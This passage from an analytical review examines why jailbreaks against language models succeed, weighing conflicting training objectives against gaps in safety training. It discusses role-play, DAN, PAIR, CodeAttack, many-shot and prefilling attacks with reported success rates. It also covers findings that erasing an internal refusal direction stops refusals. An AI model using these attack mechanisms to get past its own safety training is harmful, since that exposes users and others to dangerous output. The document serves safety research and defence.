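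Chowdhury and colleagues varied the rules and the scenario independently, but each may contribute to both conflict and unfamiliarity. A long list of output rules may be rare in safety data, and the scenario may add to the conflict by giving the model a story to continue. To separate the two causes, researchers would also have to vary the training. They could teach one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests inside such scenarios, train another copy on the same number of ordinary refusals, and then attack both with and without the rules.

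#### A study that credits one cause

Shida, Imai and Kansa reported in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026) that a compound attack on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b succeeded 71.4% of the time, against 14.3% for a single technique. They present this as evidence for mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to resist each technique separately but not the combination.

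The design can't isolate that cause. The attack has three ingredients, and Shida and colleagues report results for one ingredient alone, all three pairs and the full set. They don't report results for the other two ingredients alone or the plain request, so it is unclear what each ingredient contributes. One pair did as well as all three ingredients together.

The rates are also shares of only seven harm categories. The single technique succeeded in one category and the full attack in five, a difference that chance could produce (p = 0.10, treating the categories as independent). The researchers prepared ten prompts per category, but they report their comparison of combinations only by category.

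Even a precise result would fit other explanations. Conflict also predicts that three reasons to comply will work better than one. Shida and colleagues suggest that the combined tasks overload the model's reasoning, so that it fails to apply its safety rules. Such a capacity limit could occur even if the safety data contained many such prompts. To test for a coverage gap, they would need to train the model to refuse some combinations and then see whether it resisted others that were equally demanding.

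### Changing the training or the dose

Lyu and colleagues ran the best transfer test so far. They retrained Llama 2, keeping the number of refusals fixed and changing only where the refusals began. Researchers could run a similar test for role-play by training a model to refuse harmful requests inside one kind of story, with no demand to stay in character. They would then attack it with a different kind of story and, separately, with a demand to stay in character but no story. If the problem is a gap in coverage, the protection should extend to the new story but not to the demand. If it extends about equally to both, the training has probably changed the balance between refusing and complying.

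To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to decide in advance which inputs are similar to the training examples. If they wait for the results, they can call any input that the training protected "similar" and any input it didn't protect "different", so no result can count against the coverage explanation.

The dose test suits many-shot jailbreaking, where Anil and colleagues found that training raised the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged. This could reflect a conflict that training can offset but not remove, but it may only mean that training covered too narrow a range, since Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope by training on longer prompts with varied formats. A clean version of the test would keep the prompt's length fixed and replace harmless examples with harmful ones.

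Role-play has no obvious quantity to increase step by step. Wei and colleagues extended their combined attack by adding style rules, then a request for website content and more formatting rules. Success rose from 56% to 69% and then 94% on GPT-4, and went from 66% to 84% and then 81% on Claude. Each step added a different kind of instruction, so a slope fitted to these success rates would have no clear meaning.

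### Looking for recognition of harm

If a model complies because its objectives conflict, its internal activations should still represent the request as harmful, but they might not if its safety training didn't cover that kind of input. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for this difference directly.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model, they found one direction in the internal activity that controls refusal. They computed it by subtracting the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Erasing the direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

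Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this direction mostly doesn't represent harm. They measured the model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, which comes after the marker that closes the user's turn. At the end of the request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. Just before the answer, requests clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

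The harm direction and the refusal direction have different effects on a model's judgement of harm. Researchers asked a model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. When they pushed the model's internal activity on a harmless request along the harm direction, its answer tended to switch from "No" to "Certainly". When they pushed it along the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No".

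In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to help. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting words that models use to refuse. The objection doesn't affect their result about the harm direction, but it makes it less clear what a "refusal signal" means.

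#### Different attacks, different signals

Some jailbreaks in Zhao and colleagues' tests weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three attacks in more detail, using only prompts that succeeded. They measured both signals in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B before the model had written anything.

| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
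|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present |
| DAN role-play | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN seems to fit the conflict explanation, and CodeAttack seems to fit the coverage-gap explanation. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Either that signal isn't enough to cause a refusal, or it reflects something else on rewritten prompts.

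Once the model began to answer, the harm signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, too late to change its response. However, they defined harm at this stage by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so the signal may mostly reflect the subject of the text and might also appear in a model with no safety training.

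Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar split in their role-play prompts. They compared the model's activity on each harmful request with its activity on a matched harmless one, and measured how much of the usual difference δ survived inside the role-play:

retention = (δ_role-play · δ_plain) / ‖δ_plain‖²

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as usual in the usual direction, and 0 means none is left. On one benchmark, when role-play overcame a refusal, the value in late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the value where the answer begins was 0.26 to 0.30.

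Part of this contrast comes from the order of the prompt. The closing rules come after the request, so they can't change how the model has already processed it. The signal at the request could therefore remain no matter how unfamiliar the rules were.

Chowdhury and colleagues also added the missing difference back to the activity where the answer begins. At the best settings, three of the models refused all or nearly all of the requests under some role-play templates. The activity at that point therefore affects refusal, though the researchers derived these edits from the same requests they tested them on. In a separate test, undoing the scenario's average effect on activity raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma, so that edit did much more than restore the recognition of harm.

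#### What the internal signals can't settle

A detector may miss a harm signal that is present. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that detect harm from a model's activity. They were more than 98% accurate on the kinds of data they had trained on, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on other kinds. CodeAttack prompts look nothing like the plain requests that Chua and colleagues used to define their harm direction, so the model might represent the harm in a way that this direction misses.

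The same component can also have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked two models to judge whether requests were harmful while adjusting the attention heads that protect against continuation attacks. Switching these heads off in Llama-2-7B-Chat cut its detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, so they seem to help that model recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching them off made no difference, but making them five times stronger cut detection from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers think the heads drive refusal in Qwen, which interfered with giving the required answer.

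The two causes are hard to tell apart because a gap in coverage can occur at two points. Safety training may fail to teach the model that an encoded request is harmful, or to refuse once it has recognised harm in that setting. In the second case, the harm signal would be present and the refusal signal weak, which is the same pattern that conflict would produce. If the harm signal is present, we can therefore rule out the first gap, but we can't conclude that conflict is the cause.

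Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between the two signals by training models so that they rise together. The average success rate of four attacks fell more than fourfold on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which suggests that the link is a real weakness. But the training also included ordinary refusals, and a stronger link could work either by holding in new situations or by outweighing the model's tendency to comply.

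### How taxonomies handle mixed attacks

Attempts to classify jailbreaks face the same difficulty. Peláez-González and colleagues classify DAN and many-shot jailbreaking under competing objectives rather than in their "mixed" class for combined techniques. They classify prefilling as "output mismatched generalization", meaning that safety training doesn't fully cover the model's side of the conversation.

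Prefilling works partly because training lacks examples of it and partly because the model tends to continue the text it is given. Deng and colleagues could strengthen or weaken that tendency without changing the training data. Conflict between objectives doesn't fully explain many-shot jailbreaking, since there is evidence that broader training can make the attack's success rate rise more slowly as examples are added to the prompt.

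*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) instead allows several labels for each conversation, and most of the attack conversations it analyses needed more than one. This keeps information that a single "mixed" class would lose. Attacks that included prefix injection succeeded 31.1% of the time, while those that included encoding and obfuscation succeeded 9.4% of the time. DAN-style combinations succeeded 31.8% of the time after the researchers excluded one unusually easy task.

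These rates are a poor guide to causes. The participants chose their own techniques, so skilled attackers or easier tasks may account for some of the differences. Each technique's rate also reflects whatever else was in the conversation. The labels describe what people wrote rather than why the model complied. The same prefix injection prompt worked on GPT-4 but not on Claude v1.3, so a label for the cause would have to apply to a particular prompt and model together.

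### Is the distinction empty?

A sceptic can go further and deny that there are two causes. Suppose a model complies because its tendency to continue the text outweighs its training to refuse. The sceptic argues that the model would have refused if it had been trained on enough examples of refusing in exactly that situation. On this view, every conflict between objectives is also a case of missing data, and "competing objectives" is just another name for a gap in safety training.

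A toy model shows how much of this is right. Suppose that for one kind of input, the training data contain c examples of complying and r examples of refusing, and that developers give each refusal a weight λ. A model that fits these data perfectly, and learns nothing from other inputs, will refuse with probability

P(refuse) = λr / (c + λr)

With 90 examples of complying, 10 of refusing and a weight of 1, the model refuses 10% of the time. Raising either the weight to 9 or the number of examples of refusing to 90 makes it refuse 50% of the time, so the sceptic is right that the two repairs are indistinguishable for this one kind of input.

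There are still two differences. First, if r is zero, no weight on safety helps, because there is nothing to multiply. Second, if both kinds of example are already present, more data help only when they change the ratio. Collecting ten times as much of the same mixture has no effect, because the ratio stays at 10%.

The two explanations differ more in how they predict refusal will transfer across many kinds of input. Raising λ strengthens refusal wherever the data contain any refusals, while adding refusals for one kind of input helps on that kind and on inputs that the model treats as similar. This predicted difference is the best reply to the objection, and experiments that change the training can prove it wrong.

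Lyu and colleagues found that training on refusals that followed harmful openings helped against prefilling, while training on ordinary refusals did not, so coverage clearly mattered. But much of the protection carried over to insertion attacks. This could be because the two attacks are similar inputs, which would support the coverage explanation, or because the training weakened a pull they share, which would support the conflict explanation. Without an independent measure of similarity, the result fits both.

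The reply mostly fails for closed models. Outsiders don't know which inputs the safety data contained, so they can't tell which attacks are new to the model. They also usually can't change the weight on safety or retrain the model on chosen examples. Outsiders could not settle why prefix injection failed on Claude v1.3 by prompting alone.

With open weights, researchers can add training and measure how far the protection spreads, but developers rarely publish the original safety data. The two causes are easiest to tell apart when the same researchers control the data, the weighting and the attacks. So far, researchers have mostly done this with small models.

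### Could one mechanism replace both explanations?

Shallow safety alignment and autoregressive consistency are more specific than the two usual explanations, and it would be simpler if one of them explained all three attacks.

Shallow alignment explains prefilling well, because the attacker skips the tokens that safety training changed most. With many-shot and role-play prompts, the model writes those tokens itself, where its training to refuse should be strongest, and still complies. Shallow alignment can explain why the model doesn't stop once it has started complying, but something else must have caused it to start. Chua and colleagues' tests of the model's internals support this, since the DAN prompt had weakened the refusal signal before the model wrote anything.

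Lyu and colleagues define autoregressive consistency by how confidently a model predicts the next tokens of an answer that is already under way. The idea applies more broadly, since a run of compliant answers or a character's name at the start of a line also influences what the model writes next. But the definition would have to include patterns across a whole conversation to cover many-shot prompts, and predictions about what a character would say to cover role-play. It would then mean little more than that language models predict text from its context, which they also do when they refuse.

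A pull to continue the text also doesn't easily explain some of the details. Essays and books give a model plenty of text to continue, but they rarely make it answer a plainly stated harmful request. Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though both are characters to continue. Deng and colleagues, whose experiments are the most direct evidence for this pull, leave role-play to later work.

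The two ideas are not direct alternatives to the usual explanations. Autoregressive consistency describes one source of the pull against refusing, so it is a specific form of conflict. Shallow alignment describes where in an answer safety training has had little effect, and missing training examples are only one possible reason for that. Both make the account of prefilling more precise, but for many-shot and role-play attacks, researchers still need to ask what pulls the model towards compliance and what its safety training left out.
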